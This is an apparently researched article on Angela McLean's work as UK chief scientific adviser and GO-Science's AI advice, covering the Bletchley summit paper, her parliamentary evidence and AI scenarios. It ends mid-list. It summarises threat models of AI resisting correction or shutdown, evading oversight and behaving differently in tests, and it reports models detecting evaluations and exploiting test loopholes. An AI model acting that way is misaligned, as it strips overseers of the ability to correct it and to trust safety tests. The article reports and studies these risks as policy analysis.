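# Angela McLean as UK Government Chief Scientific Adviser and the AI work of the Government Office for Science

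## What does the Government Chief Scientific Adviser do, and what did McLean set out to do?

Dame Angela McLean is a mathematical biologist who has served since April 2023 as the UK's Government Chief Scientific Adviser (GCSA), the official who gives independent scientific advice to the prime minister and the cabinet. She also leads the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), the small office that supports the adviser. She has spent a good deal of her time on AI. GO-Science wrote a paper on the future risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, for the international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and has since published two sets of scenarios for AI in 2030. A different body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tests such models. The government set it up as the AI Safety Institute in the same month as the summit and later renamed it, as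 Say recounts in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*.

### The post

Harold Wilson appointed the first cross-government scientific adviser, the zoologist Solly Zuckerman, in 1966, according to *Government chief scientific adviser*, a guide to the role by the Institute for Government, a think tank. The Commons committee that questioned McLean in July 2023 dated the post to 1964 and counted her as its fourteenth holder. No statute defines the job, unlike the chief medical officer's, so the adviser's influence depends a good deal on who will meet them and listen. Sir John Beddington, who held the post from 2008 to 2013, called it "a conduit for advice rather than a single opinion". On that view, the adviser's main task is to find experts on a subject and pass their knowledge to ministers.

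The GCSA reports to the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, under the official *Guidance for government Chief Scientific Advisers and their Officials* as it stood in March 2025. The GCSA also heads a profession of around 10,000 government scientists and engineers. In a crisis, the adviser can convene and chair the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which gives ministers unified scientific advice. SAGE met around a hundred times during the Covid-19 pandemic.

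The GCSA is a civil servant and so works for ministers. In practice, "independent" describes only what the adviser tells them. At McLean's first hearing as GCSA, recorded in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), the chair, Greg Clark, suggested that the government's response to its consultation on AI regulation ought to have her confidence. "I can advise them," she replied. "They get to say what they want to say." Clark then asked whether there would be a public interest in her being open about her advice if ministers ignored it on something so important. She agreed that public interest was "a very important consideration" but did not promise to publish the advice.

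Nor can she speak freely about how government works. She told peers in February 2024, in the Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024), that as a civil servant there were "things I can and cannot say". One of them was how often a cabinet committee on science and technology met. (She then let slip that it had met three times since she started.)

The adviser is less exposed to the usual pressures on officials. In an October 2024 interview, the Foundation for Science and Technology's *In Conversation with Dame Professor Angela McLean*, McLean argued that chief scientific advisers should come from outside because they "ask awkward questions" and have no civil service career to protect. Most also have no operational responsibilities, so they can argue for spending money on a better class of vaccine ten years off, which is hard for an official who must use that money to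 buy this year's vaccine. McLean called this defending the future. She also thought that having almost no budget helped her, because other officials could trust what she said about research spending.

McLean can't make anything happen on her own. Rice University's *Why governments need science advice* quotes her as saying in a talk, "I cannot make them use that advice." She estimated that writing a report is about a tenth of the work, and the rest is taking it to everyone who ought to use it. At first she had little access to the top of government. Three months into the job, she had attended one cabinet discussion, about AI, and had spent no time alone with the prime minister.

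### The machinery around it

GO-Science does most of the staff work. The Government Office for Science's *About us* describes the office as "operationally independent", though it is administratively part of a larger department. Its staff assess new technologies, gather experts for quick round tables and support SAGE. They also run Foresight, a programme of reports on how a technology or trend might develop. The reports are meant to help departments plan, and they leave the choice of policy to ministers. The AI scenarios are part of this work.

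McLean also co-chairs the Council for Science and Technology (CST), the government's highest-level science advisory body. Unlike GO-Science, which is an office of civil servants, the CST is a panel of senior outside figures who advise the prime minister directly. In *Celebrating excellent science advice at the heart of decision making*, McLean (2025) cites a council letter that urged more effort to prevent heart disease and type 2 diabetes and contributed to the ten-year health plan for England. According to an advertisement for a new independent co-chair (Council for Science and Technology, 2026), the independent co-chair sets the direction of the work programme, speaks for the council in public, and chairs items that might conflict with the GCSA's role. The council's secretariat is based in GO-Science, so McLean and her staff remain close to its work.

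Most ministries have a departmental chief scientific adviser, usually a distinguished scientist or engineer on secondment from a university or industry. McLean told MPs in 2023 that there were about 20 of them, that they stay for five years, and that she met them every Wednesday morning. They answer to their own departments, but she helps recruit them and set their objectives. She relies on them to get advice acted on in ministries where she has no authority.

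The official guidance describes these advisers as an "independent challenge function". An earlier version called them "licensed dissidents". When MPs raised that phrase in January 2025, Chris Johnson, from the science department, felt "slightly uncomfortable" with it, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). Tamsin Mather, from the Ministry of Defence, preferred "critical friend", but she defended the idea that advisers on secondment can bring uncomfortable news from outside. She also said that in nearly four months in the role she had neither seen a minister nor asked to.

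### How McLean came to it

The government announced McLean's appointment on 20 February 2023, and she started on 1 April. She was the first woman in the role and succeeded Sir Patrick Vallance, whom the public knew from the televised Covid briefings.

McLean's research used mathematical models to understand how infections evolve and spread, which made her useful in the pandemic. Markson (2023) reported in *Angela McLean named first female government chief scientific adviser* that she attended SAGE regularly, acted as Vallance's deputy, and chaired SPI-M-O, the group that supplied SAGE with epidemic modelling. She had already joined the government in September 2019 as chief scientific adviser at the Ministry of Defence. After years of advising departments from outside, she thought she understood the civil service, but she later said that working in it full time was like moving to a foreign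 country and having to speak another language. She found that officials were honest but seldom candid, whereas academics are candid with one another, sometimes painfully so.

The Oxford Martin School Restatements, a series of short papers that McLean co-founded at Oxford, probably show more about her approach than any of these posts. The series began in 2013. Each paper sets out the evidence on a contested policy subject for readers without technical training, in what her official biography, *Professor Dame Angela McLean*, calls an "uncharged" form. The aim is to let people who disagree about policy argue from the same facts. Her office's 2023 paper on AI risks attempted something similar, though much of it concerned developments that had not yet happened.

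### Her priorities

McLean gave MPs a list of five priorities in July 2023. Three were about how government works: using science and technology for resilience, delivering the government's science and technology framework, and building "a more scientific civil service". The other two were AI and climate change. On AI, she then saw her task as helping the prime minister make the UK a leader in "safe and effective AI". She planned to give independent advice, make sure the government's new taskforce on foundation models (the forerunner of AISI) had enough expertise, and challenge its work.

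By the autumn the five had become four. She presented them in a public lecture on 21 November, which CaSE's *Annual Lecture 2023* (2023) records without listing them. A week later she told a Lords committee that a more scientific civil service was one of the four things she had "always said", which tidied up the history a little. Her evidence to peers in February 2024 has the full list:

- playing a part internationally in the "massive science questions of our day", among which she named climate change, AI and engineering biology
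- science for strategic advantage, which meant helping to deliver the science and technology framework
- a more scientific civil service
- science and technology for resilience

AI no longer had its own heading and now shared one with climate change and engineering biology. This doesn't suggest much of a demotion, because in the same answer McLean said that AI had taken a lot of her office's time that year and "probably always will". But she hoped GO-Science would eventually advise well-established bodies on AI, and she wanted 2024 to be the year of engineering biology. GO-Science's current list of focus areas gives climate change mitigation and engineering biology as its examples of future challenges and leaves out AI, although the office published its second set of AI scenarios in June 2026.

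The framework was Vallance's work, a plan to 2030 with ten strands and five critical technologies, including AI. McLean told MPs bluntly that she did not want to write a rival to it. She and the committee both thought that too many science strategies were never carried out, and she proposed to help deliver the existing one.

McLean's focus on resilience came out of Covid. She brought an old cigarette packet to the February 2024 hearing as a reminder of the back-of-an-envelope sums that modellers had to do in early March 2020. They knew how many people had died but not how many were infected, so they estimated infections by working backwards from deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people die today, that one infected person in a hundred dies, and that death comes three weeks after infection. Then about 1,000 people caught the virus on one day three weeks ago. If daily infections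 have doubled every week since, about 8,000 people are catching it today, and nobody knows where they are. McLean said she never wanted to be in that position again. She wanted to prepare with better data and networks of outside scientists who know about a risk before it arrives.

McLean has explained one priority, a more scientific civil service, more fully than the others. The British civil service prizes generalists, officials who can move between subjects and write clearly about almost any of them. McLean regards that as a strength, but she complained in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) that very few senior generalists had ever worked as scientists. She wanted a route for people with perhaps ten years in a university, a company or a government laboratory to join, learn how to be civil servants, and rise as generalists. When asked whether this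 would come at the expense of something else, she said she thought not.

Her example was an experiment that somebody in government (she wouldn't say where) had recently shown her. It had no replicates, which are repeats of the same treatment on another plant, patient or sample. Every treatment was different, so nobody could tell whether two results differed because of the treatments or because of ordinary variation between samples. McLean said she spotted this without knowing the field, from a lifetime of teaching science to 21-year-olds. The example shows that she wanted people in the room who would see that a piece of evidence "will not do", whatever the subject, though one anecdote can't establish how often officials miss such flaws.

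The Cabinet Secretary wanted half the entrants to the fast stream, the civil service's main graduate scheme, to have degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and McLean told MPs in 2023 that the Cabinet Office expected to achieve this. Recruiting mid-career researchers was harder. In October 2024, eighteen months into the job, she was still "working to make a programme" for people with 10 to 15 years of research experience. She wanted them to become policy officials rather than remain specialists because power in the civil service "lies in policy". She also wanted basic scientific literacy at every level, a point she repeated to her own profession in Government Science and Engineering's *Reflections on the first year as head* (2024).

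### Since July 2026

McLean is still in post. GO-Science's page, which reflects the department's reorganisation in July 2026, lists her as head of the office.

Until then GO-Science sat in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and McLean belonged to DSIT's executive team. On 22 July 2026 the government announced in a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, that it would divide up DSIT's functions. DSIT's work went to three departments, although people sometimes describe the change as a merger. Science and innovation joined the business and trade department, which became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). Digital matters went to the culture department. The Cabinet Office took AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector, and AISI. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government would drive the overall strategy. Within days the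 government had picked Patrick Vallance, McLean's predecessor, to chair the taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce* (2026).

GO-Science moved to BIST, so it no longer shares a department with AISI or the officials who run AI policy. In 2023 McLean described her contact with the government's AI office, which was then also in DSIT, as "close on daily". If she still reports to the Cabinet Secretary, as set out in the 2025 guidance, she has a way into the Cabinet Office that most people in BIST lack.

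## What did McLean and GO-Science contribute to the Bletchley Park summit?

The AI Safety Summit brought about 150 people from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society to Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the countries present signed the Bletchley Declaration, which described the risks of frontier AI in general terms and promised cooperation on them. Some also agreed with the leading AI companies that governments would test new models before release. All the countries present backed an international scientific report on what AI could do and how it might go wrong.

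GO-Science supplied a background paper for the summit, and McLean chaired one of the eight roundtables on the first day. She later joined the panel that advised on the scientific report. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had appointed two representatives, the technology investor Matt Clifford and the senior civil servant Jonathan Black, to lead the preparations.

### GO-Science's paper

GO-Science began its research in April 2023, McLean's first month in the job and some time before Sunak decided to hold a summit. By September its staff had read the literature and consulted more than 50 experts. The government published the result on 25 October as Annex A to a longer discussion paper, and labelled it research, not policy.

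In the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, GO-Science listed what models could do at the time and paired almost every ability with a failing. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, scored in the top 11% on the maths section of the SAT, an American university entrance test, but in the bottom 20% on a school competition with harder problems. It recognised a photograph of a death cap mushroom but mistook the chemical structure of xylazine, a veterinary sedative, for vitamin B1. AutoGPT was a program that had a language model set its own sub-tasks and carry them out unsupervised. According to an unverified blog, it had built an app, but other users found that it kept getting stuck in a loop.

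Experts disagreed about whether such models reasoned at all or only matched patterns in their training data. GO-Science left that open, but said the answer may matter less if the ability carries over to other tasks. Experts also disagreed about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or beats people at most mental work, would arrive. Their estimates ranged from 2025 to 2070, and some said never. GO-Science thought the concept was a poor guide to danger, since a model could be far better than people at some tasks, worse at others, and still do a lot of damage. It also warned that many of those who predicted AGI soon had a financial stake in it, while most independent experts could not look inside the models.

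The paper sorts future risks into eight kinds:

- malicious people gain new abilities
- well-meaning people use a model for the wrong job
- a model does its intended job badly, for example by making biased decisions
- AI systems interact with one another in ways nobody intended
- AI has knock-on effects on society, politics and the economy
- people lose control of an autonomous model, which then does harm
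- people come to rely on AI so heavily that they cannot undo it
- public worry about AI costs society some of the benefits

The last item is unusual because it counts too much fear of AI as a risk of AI. GO-Science expected future dangers to include larger versions of harms already visible in 2023, and concluded that working on those harms would be good preparation.

GO-Science gave most care to existential risk, which it defined as human extinction or the collapse of society. To cause either, a model would first need to gain or be given some control over something that matters, such as weapons or financial systems, and then overcome human safeguards. GO-Science described several routes to this outcome. A highly autonomous, self-improving system might pursue the goal its makers set in a way that hurts people, and stop them from correcting it or switching it off. Competition might leave one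 company so far ahead that its model underlies many critical systems, which then fail in unexpected ways. People might also gradually hand over control of critical systems until they depend on something they don't understand.

Experts disagreed sharply about how likely any of this was. Many thought the likelihood very low and saw few plausible ways it could happen. Some objected that nobody can independently test claims about hypothetical systems, and that the subject draws attention from more certain and immediate harms. GO-Science concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat, which is compatible with almost any view of the odds.

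The paper is more useful on why the experts disagreed. Much of the disagreement was about whether engineers could give a future model a reliable off switch, which depends on whether the model would acquire a goal of avoiding shutdown and on how well people could contain it. Experts also disagreed about whether dangerous abilities would arise only if somebody designed them or could emerge unplanned as models grew. This matters for policy because a government can ban people from designing a dangerous ability much more easily than it can prevent one from emerging by accident.

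There was some agreement on which characteristics would be riskiest: autonomy, the ability to evade shutdown, cooperation with other capable AI systems, self-improvement, and situational awareness, which might lead a model to behave differently in training and in use. But GO-Science found no universally agreed way to measure or test for them. Reassuring qualities such as controllability were also hard to quantify. A week later, governments and companies at the summit agreed to test new models for the most serious dangers, which still required deciding what to measure.

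### "Call to arms" and "honest brokerage"

McLean told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 28 November that the main discussion paper was "a sort of call to arms", while her office's annex was "a piece of honest brokerage" that tried to set out what different people thought.

The UK government's main paper, *Frontier AI*, states at the start that the government believes more research into AI risk is needed, and sets out to explain why. It focuses on evidence for risks, which it discusses "in order to galvanize action". GO-Science invited readers of its own paper to challenge its conclusions.

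The two papers' contents differ less than their labels suggest, as both report that experts disagree about loss of control. The main paper builds the case for worry in steps. An AI system would need a disposition to reduce human control, either because a bad actor instructs it to or because training leaves it with unintended goals. It would also need the ability to succeed against countermeasures. The government then cited early signs of such abilities, including an online study in which 1,500 people wrote about a topic with the help of an opinionated language model and often came to share its opinion. It also reported that many experts thought the danger very unlikely, while many others thought it a real possibility.

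Annex A has no equivalent of that last sentence. After the line about insufficient evidence, GO-Science described two kinds of sceptic and represented the worried experts mostly through the routes they had proposed. It also judged that focusing on unpredictable future risks would be "inefficient" if it came at the expense of clear near-term ones. I think the text leaned slightly towards the sceptics despite GO-Science's role as an honest broker, but much less than the main paper leaned the other way.

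Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, chaired the summit's roundtable on loss of control. Her conclusions, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), repeat almost word for word the statement in GO-Science's annex that nobody could yet rule out an existential threat from frontier AI "if misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled". They omit the annex's next sentence, which said that many experts considered this highly unlikely, but add that current models posed no existential risk. They also raise the possibility of restrictions on some frontier development, or even a pause.

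### How good was the paper?

GO-Science thanked its experts for contributing "often with unreasonable deadlines", and the haste shows in places. Many of the paper's references were preprints that had not yet been peer reviewed, and a few were blog posts. GO-Science also printed the scale that British intelligence analysts use to turn words into numbers, on which "highly unlikely" means a 10–20% chance and "remote chance" means anything up to 5%. According to the paper's summary, many experts considered an existential threat "highly unlikely". Taken literally, this means the sceptics put the odds of human extinction or social collapse at one in ten or higher, which is surprisingly high for sceptics. The body of the paper uses "very low likelihood" instead, which is presumably what GO-Science meant.

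The choice of experts is a bigger problem. Of the 50 people whom GO-Science thanked by name, seven worked at Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. OpenAI and Anthropic had one each and Meta none. Most of the others came from British universities and public bodies. The list included people with sharply different views, from Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned loudly about AI, to social scientists such as Jack Stilgoe. But GO-Science reported what "many" or "some" experts thought without saying how many or which ones. It warned that industry figures had commercial reasons to talk up their models, but gave readers no way to allow for this. Critics made a similar complaint about the summit as a whole. In King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), Peta Masters worried that it suited the leading developers to mystify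 non-specialists.

Several of the paper's statements about capability are now out of date, as GO-Science expected. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) record that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest far harder than the one where GPT-4 came in the bottom fifth. AI agents no longer just got stuck in loops, and by February 2026 they could reliably do some programming jobs that take a person half an hour. They have since moved on to much longer ones. GO-Science had said that future models might learn to tell a test from real use. By 2026 models were doing this more often, and were also more often exploiting loopholes in the tests.

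The finding about measurement has held up much better. Bengio and colleagues concluded that reliable safety testing before release had become harder since their previous edition, partly because models were detecting when they were being tested.

### McLean at the summit

In the weeks before the summit, the government held two dozen events with outside partners, including the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences. At a Royal Society workshop about a week before the summit, according to MCTD, a Cambridge research centre on technology and democracy, graduate students tried to get language models to produce disinformation about climate change and Covid-19. A panel discussion on AI safety followed that evening. McLean's part in these events is hard to establish, because the UK government's own account, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names no speakers. *AI Safety Summit* does report that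 participants called for a single assessment of the world's evidence on AI risk, which is more or less what the summit later commissioned.

At the summit itself, McLean chaired Roundtable 8, on what the scientific community should do. The group concluded that current models were "not the answer" and that researchers should develop new kinds, engineered for safety from the start and with off switches that nobody can remove. It also said that companies should have to prove their models safe and that scientists should design the tests. Participants wanted a list of open research questions and asked for "epistemic modesty" because so much was uncertain.

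Apart from that last request, the summary is much more definite than Annex A, where GO-Science had found that experts disagreed on whether reliable shutdown was even feasible. But a chair's summary reports the discussion, so we can't tell from it which of these points McLean herself would have defended.

McLean later told peers that the session had also called for AI safety to become "seriously scientific", with reproducibility at its core. She said that in most sciences it is shameful to publish an experiment that others cannot repeat, but that this part of AI research had no such tradition. GO-Science had already noticed part of this problem, which was that developers ran the most extensive tests on their own models, with little peer review. The published summary of Roundtable 8 has only a general line about bringing the scientific method to risk assessment. The word "reproducible" appears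 in the chair's summary of the whole summit, but there it concerns standards for how often a machine may fail. The claim that her session called for reproducible research therefore rests on McLean's own account, which is plausible given how much she cares about experimental method.

### The international report and the UK's seat

The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field, to chair the scientific report. His brief resembled the one GO-Science had set itself. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set out the procedures, required the writers to synthesise the research, state where experts agreed and explain where they disagreed, without recommending policies.

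Each country at the summit could nominate one person to an expert advisory panel. Clifford had expected the nominees to come from outside government and to be mostly academics. McLean told peers on 28 November that she would take the UK seat herself, as an adviser and not a writer. The Independent's *International expert panel for AI Safety report unveiled* reported her appointment in February 2024. The May 2024 interim edition of *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) lists another official on the panel, Canada's chief science adviser, Mona Nemer.

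Chris Johnson, chief scientific adviser at DSIT, had replaced McLean as the UK member of the panel by 4 July 2025, when the government updated its panel list, *International AI Safety Report*. Johnson only started his DSIT job in July 2024, according to UKAIRS's *Speakers And Panel Participants*, so McLean was almost certainly still the UK member for the interim edition. The handover came in the following twelve months, during which the first full edition came out in January 2025. Johnson was the UK member while Bengio's team prepared the second edition, published in February 2026.

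The seat carried little power in any case. Panel members commented on drafts at two or more meetings and saw a near-final version. If they still disagreed, they could have their dissent noted in a footnote or appendix. Bengio made the final decisions on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. By the 2026 edition, the panel's role had narrowed to "technical feedback only".

The UK had more say through the secretariat. Under the original procedures, the secretariat advised Bengio on which writers to recruit and coordinated edits after the panel had commented. Of its fourteen named staff for the 2026 edition, nine worked at AISI and five at Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal.

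## What has McLean said about AI, and what advice has followed?

McLean gave her fullest public account of her views on AI to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 28 November 2023, less than four weeks after the Bletchley summit. The committee was finishing an inquiry into large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and had heard months of conflicting evidence about how dangerous they were. The chair, Baroness Stowell, introduced McLean as the leading expert advising the government on the subject, but McLean answered several questions by saying that someone else would know better.

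### Risk and opportunity

Lord Kamall began by raising other witnesses' complaint that British AI policy had shifted from innovation to risk. McLean could see why people thought so, since her part of government had spent much of the summer on a safety summit. But she said plenty of people in government were keen to balance existing harms such as bias and disinformation, longer-term dangers like those discussed at Bletchley, and the "massive opportunities".

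Almost any split of money and attention would count as a balance, so her more specific answers are more informative. Asked what Britain needed to compete, she said that more computing power was on the way and that the country already had unusually good data. She worried more about skills. Kamall said that his son's friends wanted to go into data science but found that employers all asked for experience. McLean replied that the government should take in many such people, train them, and accept that many would leave, because the country would still have their skills.

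McLean came closest to criticising the government over disinformation, which was already causing harm. With a general election expected in 2024, she was not "completely happy" that the government was doing enough about disinformation before the vote. She wanted a public information campaign, though she stressed that this was her personal opinion and not GO-Science's. She would consult researchers who study false claims about vaccines and climate change on how to design it, and she expected them to recommend showing people the tricks of disinformation in advance.

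The committee ended up closer to Kamall's view. Its February 2024 report, *Large language models and generative AI*, said the government had become too focused on a narrow idea of AI safety and should do more about the opportunities.

### Why there were no warning signs

Baroness Fraser of Craigmaddie asked whether Britain had credible warning indicators for the worst AI risks, as it has for pandemics. McLean said that none existed, because nobody had "an engineer's description" of the steps between the present and a catastrophe. By contrast, she said she could spell out in detail what would have to happen for a swine flu case in the previous day's news to become a pandemic. (Roughly, the virus would have to pass from the first patient to other people, who would then each have to infect more than one other person on average. Health officials can measure both, so they know what to watch.)

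McLean mentioned experts who said they just didn't see a pathway to disaster from AI, but she didn't side with them. She thought opinion varied so widely because there was so little evidence, and she expected the next round of very large models to settle some of the disagreement. She also warned peers not to assume that companies were on one side of the argument and academics on the other.

Her standard may be stricter than necessary. Most proposed routes to catastrophe require a model to have certain abilities, such as evading shutdown or breaking into computers, and testers can look for those abilities without knowing which route a catastrophe would take. The AI Security Institute does something like this for hacking. It found that two recent open models, which anyone can download, performed about as well as the leading closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most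 of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap is a sort of warning indicator, because a government can use it to estimate roughly how long it has before an ability confined to a few companies is available to everybody.

The Lords committee made McLean's point in almost the same terms. It judged a catastrophe unlikely within three years but worried that nobody would see one coming. It asked AISI to publish an assessment of the engineering pathways to catastrophic risk and their warning signs.

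McLean was more confident, perhaps too confident, about nearer-term risks. She thought the government was "in a good place" on identifying them and cited, among other things, a published risk register for language models. According to a correction to the transcript, the document was one of the government's pre-summit papers, and the science department planned to publish a register in 2024. She also admitted that researchers were not very good at measuring how accurate the models were.

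Lord Hall asked whether the government's scientific advice on AI was broad enough now that AISI concentrated on risk. McLean said her job was to bring in the whole spectrum of opinion, including those who feared something dreadful and those who didn't. When the Bishop of Leeds pointed out that the old AI Council had included an ethicist and AISI had none, she agreed at once and offered to suggest one. She was less interested when Stowell asked about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded a lot of research on AI catastrophe. McLean called it "a side issue about lifestyle". Her answer kept her out of a quarrel, but Stowell had asked a fair question about where some of the worried experts got their ideas and money.

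### Testing AI like a medicine

Several peers asked whether older technologies offered any guidance. McLean didn't think the internet was a close analogy, because anybody could study how it developed, whereas even the people who built the new models could not say exactly how they worked. She also didn't accept a comparison with nuclear physics, where engineers can describe every step with an equation. She was more comfortable with a comparison to medicines, because many of them work although nobody knows why, and regulators have other ways to check that they are safe enough. For the same reason, she was wary of demands for complete transparency, and she thought meeting them might make models less effective.

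Baroness Harding asked what it would mean to regulate language models in this way. McLean replied that researchers test a new drug in a test tube, then usually in an animal, and then in a very small number of people. She said that AI did not yet have an equivalent of any of these stages, and that AISI's task was to devise them. She added that people had argued "vigorously" to her that medicine was the wrong model.

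They had a point, because AI models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, which a pill can't do. A drug company also needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a new medicine, whereas AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and depends on the companies' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They still credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release.

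AISI has also gone some way towards the properly designed experiments that McLean wanted, such as its large-scale experiments on how conversational AI persuades people, published in *Science*. But more tests have not produced much assurance. In late November 2026 AISI warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). In McLean's terms, AI still has no equivalent of the late-stage trial that would justify putting a new drug on sale.

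### Regulators

In 2023 the government planned to let existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields rather than create an AI regulator. McLean doubted that they could attract and keep the necessary staff, because people who understand a fast-moving and lucrative technology are expensive. She read out two recommendations from GO-Science: that regulators should have more freedom to set pay and conditions for technical experts, and that people should be able to take secondments between regulators and the companies they regulate. When Fraser asked whether this meant more money and more skills, McLean agreed.

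Stowell raised the risk that the second idea, staffing a regulator with people on loan from industry, could lead the regulator to see things as industry does, which economists call regulatory capture. McLean didn't deny it. She said the need for experience was great enough that the government would have to find ways to manage the risk, but she didn't suggest any. Lord Lipsey doubted that able people would take a public salary when technology companies paid so much more. McLean replied that she knew very clever people who had spent most of their careers regulating medicines for far less than a drug company would have paid them.

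She thought that clear, quick and stable rules help companies to innovate, and rejected the idea that regulation and innovation are opposites. But she said little about how such rules would be made for AI. Harding said that the government's white paper relied on a light central function to watch for risks across all the regulators, and that the committee could not find one. McLean didn't know whether it existed and suggested asking the minister, Viscount Camrose, who was due to appear next.

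McLean was very probably quoting the Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review, which Vallance began as GCSA and she took over. She did not name the work, but said it concerned innovation-friendly regulation and had started before she arrived.

### Data and copyright

McLean came closest to committing herself on who should pay for training data. Lord Foster of Bath asked whether developers should pay to train their models on public data, such as health records. She said that it depended on the purpose. If they were making something for the public to use freely, they should not pay, but if they were going to sell it, they should. (She had also warned against selling such data too cheaply, though when Stowell asked for an example she had none to hand.)

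Foster then asked whether the same rule should apply to all other data. If it did, a company that sells access to its model would have to pay the writers and artists whose work it had used. McLean said "I see where you are going" and returned to her earlier written point that the government needed a continuing dialogue about how to balance creators' rights against new technology.

Foster tried again, asking whether McLean agreed with Vallance that the copyright exceptions for text and data mining should be extended. These exceptions let people copy works for analysis by computer without asking the owner. McLean preferred to wait for the Intellectual Property Office, which was working on a voluntary code of practice. Foster objected that many copyright holders are individuals who cannot know whether a company has followed a voluntary code. McLean read out another passage, which called the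 code a pragmatic step but said that it "should not run counter to IP value creation". When Foster suggested that she had no view, she replied, "That looks like a view to me."

Her view covers what the code should avoid but leaves open whether companies need permission, which was what Foster wanted to know. Her caution is understandable, since ministers had not yet decided and the question is at least as much about law and fairness as about science. Kamall asked a more technical question, whether models would be worse if developers avoided copyrighted material. McLean said this was beyond her expertise, though she understood that for narrow tasks, including many in government, having the right data late in training matters most.

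The committee said more bluntly in its report that technology firms should not use other people's work for commercial gain without permission or payment.

### The council's advice on AI sovereignty

When Kamall asked about health data, McLean referred him to advice on public data from the CST, the council she co-chairs. In July 2025 the council went on to make six recommendations in *Building a sovereign AI chip design industry in the UK* (2025), covering training for chip designers, finance and investment, and the infrastructure and technology the industry would need.

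A year later the Council for Science and Technology sent the AI minister broader advice, made public on 19 October 2026, urging the government to draw up a plan for AI sovereignty. *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the council defined sovereignty in terms of having enough influence, and that the plan was meant to let the country make strategic choices about AI and pursue its own priorities. The council called for coordinated decisions, investment in skills, data and public trust, and trusted access to the leading models. It warned that without urgent action Britain risked becoming a "high-value AI customer", a phrase that also appears in *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan* (Daws, 2026).

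The request for access suggests that the council did not expect Britain to build everything itself. Koopman (2026), in *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*, put more weight on the council's call for urgent investment in domestic firms. These aims compete for money, but they can also support each other, because a country with something AI companies want, such as good chip designers or well-kept health data, can bargain better for access to their models.

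The advice comes from the council as a whole and can't be read as McLean's own opinion. Eighteen people attended at least part of its June 2025 meeting, including McLean, her co-chair John Browne, and Nigel Shadbolt, who co-founded the Open Data Institute (Council for Science and Technology, 2025). The government has a £1.1 billion AI sovereignty plan, which SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* describes as a move from abstract policy towards practical control of critical digital resources. The shared name alone doesn't show that the plan was a response to the council.

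### Who else advises on AI

On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the Liaison Committee, made up mostly of the chairs of Commons select committees, that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. He cited conversations with AISI and the heads of AI companies, according to the Prime Minister's Office's press notice, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The notice mentions neither McLean nor GO-Science, but it is not a full record of who briefed him.

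He also had AISI publish a letter that its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, had written to him about the growing risks. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and proposed four international "guardrails". The first is that people should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. That would require the sort of warning signs that McLean had said did not exist. AISI will publish details of new international standards for other countries to discuss.

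The prime minister also has a personal adviser on AI. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, took the job in August 2025, succeeding Matt Clifford, who had helped to prepare the Bletchley summit. Clifford later took a senior role at the AI company Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a government agency that funds ambitious research. In September 2026 Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask how the conflict of interest had been assessed and what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between Anthropic and ARIA. Stowell had raised much the same concern about secondments to regulators.

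Vallance's AI Taskforce has also existed since July 2026. McLean's role is different, and she described it in 2023 when Lord Hall asked her what AISI was leaving out. She said she had suggested experts to AISI and "chivvied" her counterparts abroad to join the panel for the international scientific report. Mostly, she wanted to prepare the rest of government for large changes, and her staff had just tested a set of scenarios for 2030 on some of the most senior officials in Whitehall.

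## What do the AI 2030 scenarios say, and how well do they hold up?

GO-Science uses "scenario" to mean a coherent description of one plausible future. It doesn't assign probabilities to its scenarios. It expects officials to test a plan by imagining it in each scenario and looking for where it fails. It wrote its first AI scenarios in 2023, alongside its paper for the Bletchley summit, and replaced them in June 2026.

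### How GO-Science built the first set

The method is mostly a way of choosing which futures to write about. For the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), staff began with 27 factors that were both important and hard to predict, such as whether AI would learn to improve itself. They grouped these into five critical uncertainties:

- capability, or what AI can do
- ownership, access and constraints, or whether a few companies control AI or almost anybody can run it
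- safety
- how much people and businesses use AI
- geopolitics, mainly how far countries cooperate

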